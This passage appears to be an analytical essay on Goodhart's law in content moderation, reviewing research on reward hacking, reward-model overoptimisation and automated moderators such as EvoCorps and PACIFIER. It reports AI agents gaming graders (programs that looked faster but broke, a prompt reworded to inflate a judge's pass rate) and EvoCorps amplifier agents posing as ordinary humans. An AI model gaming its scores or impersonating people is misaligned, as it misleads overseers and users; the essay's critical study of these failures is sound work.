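The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the best-of-n case. Suppose an engineer tries fifty demotion thresholds on fifty random groups of users and keeps the threshold whose group posted the least abuse. Part of that result was luck, which will not carry over when the engineer applies the threshold to the whole platform. Every inexact measure has this problem, and longer trials and larger groups can reduce it but not eliminate it.

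Extremal failures occur when selection pushes the score beyond the range in which anyone checked it. Suppose a platform has only ever demoted 0% to 5% of posts, and demoting x% improves relations between two groups by x − 0.05x² points. Over that range, the gain is close to a straight line of about 0.8 points per percentage point demoted. An optimiser that uses this line will demote 20% of posts for a predicted gain of 16 points, but the true gain at 20% is zero, and demoting more than 20% makes relations worse. Here the analysts fitted too simple a formula. In other cases, the formula is correct under ordinary conditions but a different relationship holds at the extremes, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument can register.

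In the causal variant, the moderator's own action breaks the link between the toxicity score and hostility. Hostile people write rude posts, which raise the score, so the score normally carries some information about hostility. If the platform installs a tool that rewrites every post politely before publishing it, the score will drop, but hostility may not change at all. This can happen even if the platform understood the score correctly beforehand, because the score did track hostility until the platform began to edit the wording.

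The adversarial variant requires other people with aims of their own. If a platform pays volunteers for each quarrel they calm, some may start quarrels so that they can calm them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that colonial officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. They also describe agents who are not under any incentive scheme but know which metric the authority will use, and act so that selection on that metric serves their own ends.

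These failures often occur together, and fixing one may not fix another. Averaging the toxicity score over several more weeks would reduce the effect of luck on the results for the engineer's fifty thresholds, but it would not make the score a better measure of hostility in machine-polished posts.

### When a score is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues set the strictest standard of safety. They call a score hackable if one policy can score higher than another but have a worse outcome. They prove that if the optimiser can choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, a score is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the outcome does, or if either the score or the outcome is the same for every policy.

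The condition is so demanding because policies can mix actions at random. Suppose ignoring a quarrel, warning the participants and replying to them have average scores of 0, 1 and 2, and average outcomes of 0, 1.5 and 2. The score and the outcome rank these three actions in the same order, but they can rank mixtures of them differently. A policy that replies to a random 60% of quarrels and ignores the rest averages 1.2 on both measures, so it has a higher score than always warning but a worse outcome. If the platform can choose only from a finite list of policies, there are always scores that differ from the outcome in some respect and are still unhackable. A short list of fixed strategies is therefore easier to make safe than a learning system that can adjust its behaviour by degrees.

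*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition is clearly too restrictive, because almost every useful score fails it. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, and that a hackable score is far from certain to lead to hacking. The theorem guarantees only that the score and the outcome rank some pair of policies differently, not that training will ever move from the better policy to the worse one.

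In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran many experiments in small artificial worlds such as grids and trees. They paired random true rewards with proxies that differed from them by varying amounts, optimised the proxies increasingly strongly and recorded the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then declined. That percentage depends on how they sampled worlds and rewards, so it doesn't estimate the rate on real platforms, but it does show that the decline is neither universal nor rare.

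Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The available policies are like the floor of a room with straight walls, and the optimiser is like a person who keeps walking in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the score improves towards the north-east and the outcome towards the north-north-west, the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, so at first every step north-east improves both. Once the walker reaches the north wall, they can raise the score further only by going east along it, which makes the outcome worse. The limits on what a policy can do therefore make a roughly accurate score harmful to optimise, even though the definitions of the score and the outcome stay the same. They use this picture to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline.

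### Reward models since 2022

The best-known evidence from language models concerns reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI studied what happens when this training goes too far. They used a "gold standard" reward function in place of people's real preferences, trained other reward models on its judgements and optimised a language model against those models. The trained reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold-standard rating rose and later fell. Karwowski and colleagues note that the fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data.

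This rise and fall was once the standard picture of over-optimisation, but later work treats it as one of several possibilities. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) analysed systems that generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that they found conditions in which the outcome improves throughout, rises and then falls, declines at once, or declines and then recovers. Error alone doesn't determine which of these happens. A constant bias, for instance, does no harm because it leaves the answers in the right order.

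Kwa and colleagues found the 2022 result puzzling. They measured the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and the distributions looked mostly light-tailed. Under their theorem, light-tailed error that is independent of the outcome shouldn't produce a decline. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, so that whatever gives an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Dependent errors seem more relevant to moderation, since a grader's bias can shift with the way people write.

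### Changing weights, selecting outputs and rewriting prompts

A developer can run into the same failure without training a model. Wahi compares three ways of optimising a language model, and each corresponds to a way of choosing moderation strategies. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Live experiments and simulated searches select among candidate strategies. A system that copies its high-scoring past actions into a language model's instructions rewrites the model's prompt.

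Training can make a behaviour common even if the original model almost never showed it. Selection only returns outputs that the original model produces, so it needs many samples to find a rare fault in the grader. The KL divergence of the selected outputs from the original model's distribution cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of samples, which is about 6.9 for a thousand samples. People can read a prompt, compare versions and undo changes. But limiting a prompt's length does not usefully limit its effects, because one added line can change a model's behaviour considerably.

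In Wahi's artificial model, limiting a method's reach protects against a score that overrates outputs that are rare at the start, but not against one that overrates an output that is already common. The model has only five possible outputs and uses simple formulas in place of real training and real prompts. The average outcome starts at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, the score overrates two rare outputs. Selection first raises the average to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 with thousands of samples. The training formula peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40, while the prompt formula, which has a more limited reach, ends at 0.60. In the other version, the score overrates a worthless output that is already the most common. All three methods then lower the average, and the prompt formula ends at 0.04.

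These are calculations, and Wahi reports no new experiments with language models. But he describes a case from a production system in which a language model judged how well another model explained the defects it had found. One revision of the prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Anyone could have read the revised prompt, but no one could have told from the higher pass rate alone that the system had not improved.

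### A case in which gaming declined

One recent experiment suggests that selecting AI agents by a score does not always make them better at gaming it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an AI system repeatedly rewrite the code of a research agent, whose job is to improve other software. The system graded each new version on a set of research tasks and kept the version with the highest grade. In an eight-day run, it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

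The researchers tested this on a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. Each agent had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and could see only how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then used the programs to train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the program had seemed at least slightly faster in isolation but then crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up in actual use. The original agent did this in 55% of 38 test cases, a version from the middle of the run in 39%, and the final version in 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed by hand over two years also did so in 39%.

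So selecting by a numeric grade does not always increase gaming, even on tasks that were not used in the selection. This fits the theory, which predicts harm only under certain conditions. The result is also modest, since the fall from 55% to 32% across 38 cases means nine fewer instances of hacking. The researchers work for Weco AI, which built the system, and they cannot tell which of the rewrites caused the improvement. One possible cause is an instruction in the final version reminding the model that hidden data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions.

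The experiment also made gaming harder than it would be on a platform that selects strategies by their visible scores. While working on a task, an agent saw only a public score, but its survival depended on a grade from separate data that it never saw. In three such runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had scored higher than the current version on the public score but lower on the hidden grade. Selection by the public score would have favoured those rewrites.

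A platform could copy part of this arrangement by choosing strategies based on how they perform in new discussions. That would expose a strategy that worked only in the discussions used to develop it. But if the same grader scored the new discussions, a strategy that exploited one of the grader's blind spots would score just as well. Srikanth and colleagues could check whether a program was really faster by running it, but no test for hostility between groups is as quick or conclusive.

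## How a strategy can lower the score without improving the discussion

No quick test exists for hostility between groups, so a platform usually judges a moderation strategy by its score alone. A strategy can lower the score without improving the discussion in at least six ways. It can remove the people who raise the average, make people hide opinions they still hold, add moderate posts, steer writers towards wording that the grader scores low, or push conflict into places that nobody measures. The choice of which dates or threads to measure can also favour it. Some of these have legitimate uses, so whether they count as gaming depends on what the platform wanted to achieve.

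### What counts as gaming

A strategy games a score when it causes the score to improve without improving the outcome. With random error, the score improves by chance. Suppose a platform tries out a new warning in a week when its angriest users happen to be on holiday, and its toxicity score falls. The warning did nothing, so the fall will probably disappear when the platform repeats the trial. If the warning instead annoys the angriest users so much that they delete their accounts, the score will fall in every trial, however large, and repeating the trial will make the warning look like a well-established success.

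A strategy can lower the score by improving the discussion or by gaming the score. It can also do both, for example by persuading some users and banning others. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of a fall came from gaming than to classify strategies as honest or dishonest.

Users can also work against a moderator's rules, for example by replacing a letter in a slur with a digit to evade a filter, or by exploiting the reporting system as a group to report an opponent's civil posts as abuse. Gaming is different because it concerns the score by which the platform judges those rules. But evasion can lead to gaming, even when nobody intends to game the score. If a platform compares ten filters by how much toxicity its grader finds afterwards, the filter with the best score may be the one that led users to switch to coded insults the grader misses.

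### One hundred commenters

Suppose 100 people comment in a discussion, and a grader places each of them on an extremity scale from 0 (neutral) to 1. Twenty stand at 0.9 and eighty at 0.2, so the mean is (20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.2) ÷ 100 = 0.34. The platform wants people to hold less extreme views, and it compares three strategies:

- ban 15 of the 20 extreme commenters;
- bring in 40 new accounts, each of which posts one neutral comment;
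- persuade all 20 extreme commenters to moderate their views to 0.7.

Each change in the mean has two parts. The within-person change is the change in the average of the people who were present throughout. The composition effect is the rest, which comes from people leaving or joining.

| Strategy | Mean afterwards | Composition effect | Within-person change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban 15 extreme commenters | 0.241 | −0.099 | 0 |
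| Add 40 neutral comments | 0.243 | −0.097 | 0 |
| Persuade 20 to move to 0.7 | 0.300 | 0 | −0.040 |

Ranking the strategies by score puts persuasion last, although it is the only one that changes anyone's views. To match the ban's score, the persuader would have to bring all 20 people down from 0.9 to about 0.41. Even if the ban backfired and the 85 people who stayed each became 0.05 more extreme in protest, the mean would be 0.291, still lower than after persuasion. In the four-user example, silencing users also scored better than persuading them, on a different index.

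### Gaming without intent

A program that sorts the three strategies by score will choose the ban, even if nobody wants a misleading result. Here a person had to put the ban on the list, but a blind search over ordinary settings can also arrive at a strategy that nobody proposed.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) simulates a search of this kind. An authority, which could be a government or a social media platform, governs 100,000 people. Each person has a fixed level of dissent they would like to express, and a level of boldness, which is how much they mind holding back relative to how much they mind punishment. The authority sets how much dissent it tolerates, how closely it watches and how severely it punishes. In each round it changes one setting slightly at random and keeps the change if it reduces the sum of the dissent people express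 and the burden of punishing them. The authority doesn't know what people privately think, and it doesn't plan ahead.

Users compare the penalty for posting their real opinion with the loss from holding back. Suppose a platform sees every post, tolerates dissent up to 0.3 and imposes a penalty of 1.5 on anything above that. A user whose opinion is 0.8 must hold back by 0.5 to avoid the penalty, and loses 0.5 times their boldness by doing so. At a boldness of 2, the loss is 1, which is less than the penalty, so the user posts at 0.3 although their opinion is still 0.8. At a boldness of 4, the loss is 2, so the user posts at 0.8 and accepts the penalty.

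In the run that Daymude and colleagues describe, the authority starts by relaxing its rules, because punishing nearly everyone would be too great a burden. After about 250 rounds it tolerates everything. It then gradually lowers its tolerance while raising surveillance and severity. Each time the limit drops, people with strong views tone down what they say a little more to stay within it. By round 5,000 hardly anyone expresses dissent, so the authority hardly needs to punish. A platform in this position would record very little extremity and very few bans, even though none of its users had changed their opinions.

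So a search can produce near-total silence without any plan to silence people. The simulated authority's goal was to reduce expressed dissent, so the silence is a success by that standard. It would be gaming if expressed dissent were meant to stand for something else, such as how dissatisfied people are. However, when people's average dissent is moderate and their average boldness is high enough, the search almost never finds the repressive settings, and the authority ends up tolerating nearly everything. The people in the model also cannot leave, whereas many users of a real platform would.

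### Removing people

In June 2020 Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits, closed about 2,000 of them for promoting hate, in what researchers call the Great Ban. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed 16,540 regular members of 15 popular subreddits closed in the ban. They scored the toxicity of these users' comments elsewhere on Reddit for the seven months before the ban and the seven months after. After the ban, 2,577 of the users (15.6%) posted nothing more, compared with about 2% of a comparison group. Those who left had an average toxicity score of 0.167 before the ban. The average for the 13,963 who stayed fell from 0.147 to 0.141.

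These figures allow the same split as in the invented example. The mean for all users was about 0.150 before the ban and 0.141 after it. About two thirds of that fall (0.006) was within-person change among users who stayed, and the rest (0.003) was a composition effect. The composition effect was small mainly because the users who left had been only slightly more toxic than the rest. Even so, comparing only the two overall averages would have overstated the change in people's behaviour by half.

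Individual reactions also varied widely. About 5% of those who stayed had their toxicity scores rise by more than 0.1, about two thirds of the average score before the ban. Cima and colleagues add that these users had a limited overall impact, as most did not post more or attract more attention than before. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same users, put the average reduction in toxicity among those who stayed at 6.6%. The later analysis, which used means instead of medians and allowed for changes in the comparison group, put it at 4.1%.

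Neither analysis includes comments in the closed subreddits. The regular members had posted 2.2 million comments there in the months before the ban, and all of that activity stopped. The averages therefore understate how much the ban changed Reddit's content.

### Moving conflict elsewhere

In their earlier paper, Cima and colleagues argue that the departure of some of the most toxic users seems to have moved the problem elsewhere rather than solved it. Their data cover only Reddit, so they cannot tell how many of these users moved to another site, came back under a new name or stopped posting.

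Some displaced users stay on the same site. After Reddit banned two hateful subreddits, FatPeopleHate and CoonTown, in 2015, about 20% of the affected accounts became inactive, according to research cited in *Reddit Rehab* (2025). Those who stayed used much less hate speech. But Cima and colleagues cite a finding that a considerable number moved to other subreddits and doubled their posting. A score computed only for the banned communities would not have covered these users.

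Other communities moved to new sites together. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) examined r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both set up their own websites when Reddit imposed sanctions on them. According to the summary in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), participation fell, but some of the content may have become more extreme. The 2026 paper also reports that some communities survive a move better than others. GreatAwakening, which promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, was better at rebuilding its old connections on another site than FatPeopleHate was.

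That other site was Voat, an imitation of Reddit with very little moderation, which closed in 2020. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to people who were already there, using six general-interest forums on subjects such as jokes, games and technology. Average toxicity in these forums rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 in 2018, while it stayed flat in Reddit's own forum for jokes. People who had joined since the latest Reddit ban made up 60–80% of active users in most periods. They rarely became central figures, and in most months fewer than 5% had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of the existing users. Tomašević and colleagues conclude that the newcomers changed the forums by sheer numbers.

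The study does not prove that Reddit's bans caused the rise. The researchers could not follow individuals from one site to the other, so their newcomers include people who found Voat for other reasons. The dates at which toxicity changed course are also scattered between 2015 and 2020, whereas a single ban with a strong effect would have produced a cluster. The six Voat forums collected only about 1.4 million posts and comments over the site's lifetime, compared with 228 million in their Reddit counterparts. Even a doubling of toxicity on Voat therefore adds little to the total for both sites, though it may have mattered a great deal to people who had joined Voat to share jokes.

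### Adding moderate posts

The 40 neutral comments in the example came from new accounts, but a strategy can also dilute a discussion using only existing commenters. Suppose each of the 80 moderate commenters writes one more comment at 0.2, perhaps because an AI agent has thanked them and asked a friendly question. If the score averages comments, it falls from 0.34 to (18 + 32) ÷ 180 = 0.28, again lower than after persuasion, even though all 20 extreme comments are still there.

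Averaging each user's comments first and then averaging across users would bring the score back to 0.34. Tomašević and colleagues calculate toxicity this way so that prolific users count no more than others. This method does not help against new accounts, because each one counts as another user. EvoCorps leaves its AI agents' own comments out of its extremity score, which prevents the most obvious form of dilution, but the bland replies that the agents draw from ordinary users still count.

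### Hiding opinions

Splitting a change into composition and within-person parts does not reveal every kind of gaming. Suppose the 20 extreme commenters keep their views but write comments that the grader scores at 0.5 because they fear a ban. The mean falls to 0.26, and the whole fall of 0.08 counts as within-person change because the same people are writing differently. That is twice the fall that persuasion produced. Measuring opinions in private could distinguish this case from persuasion, provided people answered honestly.

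People adjust what they say in public. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, used 390 survey responses and 20 interviews to ask social media users how their posts differed from their private beliefs. Users were less likely to express their opinions if they had larger audiences, posted less often or felt less supported. Many of those who did speak adjusted what they said towards what they thought was the group's norm. These self-reports show an association with the community around the users, not the effect of any particular moderation strategy.

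Moderation can even silence people who have never broken a rule. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) shows how, using a mathematical model of a platform with a majority group and a minority group. Some members of each group write toxic posts, and the rest write civil ones. The moderator removes a share of the toxic posts, regardless of which group they come from. With fewer posts competing for attention, each remaining post reaches more readers. Whether its author welcomes this depends on how those readers react.

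Take a platform on which 70% of users belong to the majority, and suppose that when readers judge a post, they give 60% of the weight to its side and 40% to its tone. In the model, a civil post then gets the following reactions:

| Reader | Chance of a positive reaction | Chance of a negative reaction |
|---|---|---|
| From the author's own group | 50% | 25% |
| From the other group | 20% | 55% |

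If a negative reaction hurts as much as a positive one pleases, the average reader is worth 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.35 = +0.07 to a majority author and 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.35 = −0.17 to a minority author. A wider audience therefore encourages the majority to post more and the minority to post less, even though the rule is neutral and both authors were civil. On this 70:30 platform, that happens whenever the weight on a post's side is between 36% and 83%. Below that range, removing toxic posts encourages civil authors in both groups to post more, and above it, they post less.

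Less toxic content remains in every case, so a toxicity score always improves. Some polarisation scores would improve too. If the two groups stand at −1 and +1 and the minority's share of posts drops from 30% to 20%, the variance of expressed opinions falls from 0.84 to 0.64, although nobody has changed their mind. Showing people mainly posts from their own side would protect minority authors from hostility, but Bao and Liu find that it also narrows those authors' reach and can revive toxicity within each group.

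This result is theoretical, and the Great Ban gives it only weak support. Bao and Liu cite the ban as a case in which less toxic users posted less or stopped posting. In Cima and colleagues' figures, the affected users' comments elsewhere on Reddit fell by 32%, but the comparison group's fell by 28% over the same period. The users who left were also more toxic on average than those who stayed.

### Steering wording

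An AI moderator that suggests edits before a post appears can steer writers towards phrases that the grader scores low. For example, it might learn to suggest opening with "I can see both sides" if that lowers a comment's extremity score by one level, whatever claim follows. A grader that gave equivalent wordings the same score would not reward this.

Users may make such edits unprompted. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models users who each have a message they would sincerely write. They can gain attention by shifting it towards a harmful trend, but shifting it takes effort. If the shifted post would cross the filter's line, many users post exactly at the line instead. For example, suppose the line is at 0.5 on a harmfulness scale and two users would each shift their posts by 0.4 if there were no filter. The milder user, whose sincere message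 is at 0.2, would post at 0.6, and the harsher user, whose sincere message is at 0.6, would post at 1.0. With the filter, both post at 0.5.

The score improves in both cases, and both posts are closer to what the users sincerely mean. But the two posts now look equally harmful, although the milder user is still overstating a view and the harsher user is understating one. Ahmadi and colleagues treat the harsher user's edit as beneficial because the published post follows the guidelines. That is reasonable if the aim is to reduce harmful content, but it is a mistake if the score is meant to measure what people believe. They recommend placing the line where many posts will be close to it, which would make this ambiguity common. Their experiments use only artificial data, so they don't show how often people respond this way.

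Cima and colleagues describe an experiment in which Twitter showed a warning to people who were about to post a toxic tweet. The warning generally reduced such tweets, but a small minority of people edited theirs to be more toxic. Toxicity scores don't measure whether those who softened their tweets also felt less hostile.

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, examined what happens to a score when writers keep adapting to it. They studied search results rather than moderation. One language model ranked documents such as product descriptions and news articles, and a simple statistical model identified the features that the top tenth shared. Another language model then rewrote some of the remaining documents to match those features, with instructions to preserve the facts. A third language model judged the documents' quality. After 20 rounds, the correlation between a document's quality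 and its resemblance to the top tenth had fallen in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average. In three of the areas, the researchers also tried rewriting towards randomly chosen features, and the correlation fell less or rose slightly.

The documents did not generally get worse. Their average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in one. The correlation was also weak from the start. The experiment therefore supports only the modest claim that adapting to a grader makes the grader's preferences less informative. It does not establish how much harm this does.

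### Choosing dates and threads

Arguments flare up and die down by themselves. Suppose extremity averages 0.34 in ordinary weeks and 0.42 in the week of an election. A strategy that starts in election week and has no effect will appear to have lowered the score by 0.08 a fortnight later. This error cancels out if the platform tests all its strategies on random groups of users over the same weeks. But a system that logs its past actions and copies those that preceded a fall in the score would still make the error, and would learn to step in when a quarrel was at its worst and about to cool down anyway. This counts as gaming because the resulting policy would look effective every time, not just by chance.

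A strategy can also lower the score by changing which threads are counted. EvoCorps counts only discussions with more than 50 comments. Suppose there are two threads of 60 comments each, a heated one that averages 0.6 and a calm one that averages 0.2, for a combined score of 0.4. If a moderator locks the heated thread at 50 comments, that thread is no longer counted and the score drops to 0.2. The limit may be a sensible way to exclude trivial threads when nobody is selecting strategies by their scores, but when strategies are selected that way, they can exploit it.

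### When fewer extreme posts are the aim

A moderator might reply that bans exist so that people see fewer extreme posts, and that the platform never promised to change anyone's mind. If that is the aim, the composition effect is itself the improvement, and the fall in the mean score may understate it. In the 100-commenter example, the ban reduces the number of extreme commenters by 75%, from 20 to 5, while the mean falls by only 29%.

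Adding the 40 neutral comments achieves far less, although the resulting score is almost the same. A reader who sees ten random comments will see an average of 1.4 extreme ones instead of 2, and a reader who reads the whole thread will still see all 20. Mean extremity is therefore a poor score even for this aim. Counting how often people see an extreme post would be better.

The ban should be judged differently if the platform has other aims. If the platform wants to protect someone from harassment, the ban succeeds as long as the harassers don't return under new names or pursue their target on another site. If it wants less abuse across the whole internet, the result depends on where banned users go. The studies of migration point to fewer active people but, in some places, more extreme content, so total abuse could rise or fall. If the platform wants people to hold less extreme views or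 groups to be less hostile, the lower score after a ban is gaming, because the score would have fallen just as far if nobody had changed. If it wants open debate, the silence of civil minority users is a loss even when the toxicity score improves.

The same moderation step can improve one outcome while worsening another. Before the Great Ban, Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald by removing it from search results and asking visitors to confirm that they wanted to enter. It later restricted the community further. In research that Cima and colleagues summarise, activity and toxicity fell after these steps, but political polarisation rose and members shared less accurate news. Other researchers found that the quarantine had little effect. Anyone who chose the aim after seeing these results could call the quarantine a success or a failure, so a platform has to state its aim before it compares strategies.

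## What AI systems built to lower these scores have shown

Published automated moderators should be a good place to look for gaming, because their builders had to write the aim down as a formula. Researchers usually report how far a system moved its own score, and sometimes a few other measures, but they rarely check whether the score could have moved that far without the discussion getting any better. Nearly all the results also come from simulations in which language models or simple equations play the users.

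### EvoCorps

EvoCorps, the team of AI agents that joins simulated discussions to calm them, has four kinds of agent. An analyst rates each thread and flags those that look heated. A strategist plans the response, and a leader writes a carefully argued comment. Amplifiers then support the leader with replies under many identities, such as ordinary users, technical experts and community figures.

After each round, the system calculates a reward:

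reward = fall in average extremity + rise in average sentiment

The system stores the round's action in memory only if the reward passes a threshold, and the strategist consults that memory when planning the next response. The reward also raises or lowers the standing of the leader's arguments in the system's library. The underlying language models never change, so the system learns only by reusing what scored well.

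Lin and colleagues ran EvoCorps among 50 simulated ordinary users for 30 rounds. The users read a stream of news in which a language model had rewritten some real stories to be more extreme. Factual corrections arrived four rounds later. When a negative story appeared, 15 malicious accounts posted hostile comments under it and used likes to push two of them up the thread. The table shows the average scores for ordinary users' comments over the whole run, on scales from 0 to 100.

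| Condition | Extremity | Sentiment | Toxicity | Argument quality | Comments with a fallacy | Comments with a checkable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 44.7 | 33.4 | 8.2 | 43.0 | 36.1 | 27.9 |
| Attack, no defence | 45.1 | 25.1 | 9.7 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 27.0 |
| Attack, fact-checks and takedowns | 41.8 | 29.0 | 8.7 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| Attack, EvoCorps | 31.1 | 39.2 | 7.9 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 31.3 |
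| Attack, EvoCorps without amplifiers | 43.2 | 26.9 | 9.5 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 27.1 |

Extremity started at about 20 in every condition, so it still rose under EvoCorps, but more slowly. EvoCorps's final score is more than ten points lower than the score with takedowns, but the comparison favours EvoCorps because only EvoCorps was designed to lower the score in the table. The takedown system removed posts that a fact-checking model judged false with more than 90% confidence, three rounds after they were published.

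The discussion that nobody attacked ended at 44.7, almost as high as the one that was attacked and not defended. The attack therefore explains hardly any of the final extremity, although it made the tone much more negative. With EvoCorps, ordinary users ended up expressing milder views than when neither side interfered, so it did much more than cancel the attack. A platform might welcome that, but it would be steering the discussion as well as protecting it.

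Lin and colleagues also removed one role at a time. Without the analyst, final extremity was 33.5, only slightly worse than with the full team. It was 41.0 without the strategist, 41.9 without the leader and 43.2 without the amplifiers. The last three results overlap within the reported spread, so the plan, the leading comment and the support for it all seem necessary. Lin and colleagues nevertheless call the amplifiers the dominant lever, because the leader's well-argued comment had almost no effect on any measure when nobody appeared to agree with it (bottom row of the table).

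That agreement is simulated grassroots support, which critics of political campaigns call astroturfing. The strategist is instructed to use at least 30 agents on the most extreme threads, and at least 50% more if the thread is popular, which would put at least 45 of these accounts among 50 ordinary users. The amplifiers are told to write "like a real human interacting in the moment". None of the six measures would get worse if users were deceived about how many people disagreed with them.

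In their ethics statement, Lin and colleagues say that any real deployment must label the agents as automated and never let them pose as people. But they tested only unlabelled amplifiers. People may give less weight to fifteen replies from a platform's own software than to fifteen from strangers, and Lin and colleagues accept that real users might resist an intervention just because it came from a machine. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the labelled version they would be willing to deploy would work.

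There is also evidence that EvoCorps did more than game its score. Its agents could not dilute the average with their own mild comments, because Lin and colleagues scored only ordinary users. All three measures of argument improved, although none was part of the reward. More comments cited a source, and there would be no obvious reason for that if the agents had only led users to choose blander wording.

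GPT-4o mini graded fallacies, evidence and general argument quality, as it did extremity and sentiment. Its list of fallacies includes personal attacks and emotional language, so a calmer comment will tend to contain fewer fallacies even if the reasoning is no better. The evidence score depends on whether a comment names a checkable source, not whether the source supports the claim, so users who repeated a reference from an amplifier's reply would raise it. The general argument-quality score is less closely tied to tone, and it rose by only three points compared with no defence. The ordinary users probably did write better comments, but these measures can't show whether they had changed their minds.

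In every round, Lin and colleagues showed three users the same extreme story and recorded each user's opinion of it, without adding the question to the user's memory. They publish one user's answers as an illustration. That user grew angry and distrustful when the attack met no defence, but became sceptical and asked for evidence when EvoCorps was present. The answers of one selected user are anecdotal. Asking all 50 users the same questions and scoring their answers would have been much more informative than another grade for tone.

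### PACIFIER

Given a network and a number of users to act on, PACIFIER produces an ordered list of users, and the moderator takes the same action on each in turn. Liao and colleagues tested three actions: changing a user's internal opinion to neutral, holding the user's expressed opinion at neutral, and removing the user. The score is the mean squared index of expressed opinions from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, divided by its starting value and averaged over all the steps. For example, if three steps bring the index from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.4. Plans that lower the index early therefore score better.

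The system learned by reinforcement learning on artificial networks of no more than 50 users, each made of two opposing camps with a few ties between them. Liao and colleagues then applied it without further training to 15 real Twitter networks, the largest with 155,599 users. They compared it with the best rival method for each action:

- For changing internal opinions, PACIFIER scored 7.4% worse than BOMP, an older analytical method, on the ten networks small enough for BOMP to handle.
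- For holding expressed opinions at neutral, it scored 21.1% better than acting on the users with the highest PageRank, a measure of how central someone is in a network.
- For removing users, it scored 19.2% better than the PageRank method.

These percentages cannot show which action works best, because each compares PACIFIER with a rival using the same action. The scores from tests on artificial networks are not a ranking either, although they look more comparable. The best version of PACIFIER scored 0.26 for changing internal opinions, 0.07 for holding expressed ones and 0.23 for removal. But Liao and colleagues do not say that the three plans act on equal numbers of users, and after a removal they calculate the index over only the remaining users. They also trained PACIFIER for removal on separate networks with a higher minimum size.

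A fair comparison needs the same network and the same budget. Suppose Ann and Ben hold the opinion +1 and Cara and Dev hold −1, as in the earlier example, but Ben and Cara are now friends too, so the four form a chain with Ann and Dev at the ends. The moderator's budget lets it act on two people. Whichever action it uses, the index falls most when it acts on Ann and Dev.

| Action on Ann and Dev | What Ben and Cara express | Index |
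|---|---|---|
| None | +0.43 and −0.43 | 0.35 |
| Persuade both to hold 0 | +0.29 and −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Hold both at 0 in public | +0.25 and −0.25 | 0.03 |
| Ban both | +0.33 and −0.33 | 0.11 |

Holding people's public statements at neutral again scores best, although all four people still hold the same beliefs as before. The ban lowers the index by leaving only the two people who have a friend on the other side. Its score depends on how many users the moderator divides by. If the moderator divided by the original four and counted the banned pair as zero, the ban would score 0.06, almost as good as persuasion.

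Liao and colleagues did not test for this kind of gaming, although they set the users' internal opinions themselves and could have reported the mean square of those opinions next to the index. If every internal opinion starts at +1 or −1, the mean square would stay at 1 however many expressed opinions the moderator fixed, but would fall to 0.9 if the moderator persuaded a tenth of the users to move to 0.

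Liao and colleagues also assumed the opinions in the Twitter networks, without asking users what they thought. The networks came from an earlier collection that had already divided each one into two camps, and Liao and colleagues gave everyone in one camp an opinion of +1 and everyone in the other −1. They kept only the networks that then had an index above 0.4. The actions always succeed completely, so persuasion turns a committed partisan neutral in one step, which no known method of persuasion does.

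PACIFIER draws up its whole list from the initial state of the network, without checking how opinions respond along the way. On artificial networks, its scores were on average within 0.21% of those of a version that could recalculate opinions after every step. But the simulated people respond exactly as they did in training. On a real platform, a moderator would mainly need to check how people respond.

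The paper does establish that searching for such plans has become much faster. On networks of 400 to 500 users, a method that tries every possible next step took about 35 hours, while PACIFIER took about three and a half minutes. PACIFIER needed a minute and a half for the largest Twitter network. A platform could use the time saved to compare many more plans, and so optimise the index harder.

### Controllers with several objectives

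A designer can make some kinds of gaming unprofitable by adding what they damage to the objective. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, tried this with methods that engineers use to keep a machine or a chemical process near its intended state. Their simulated platform has 10,000 users and runs for 100 steps. The moderator tries to keep three quantities near a target: the total harmfulness of posts, the number of posts (activity) and the reactions they attract (engagement). For each quantity, the loss is:

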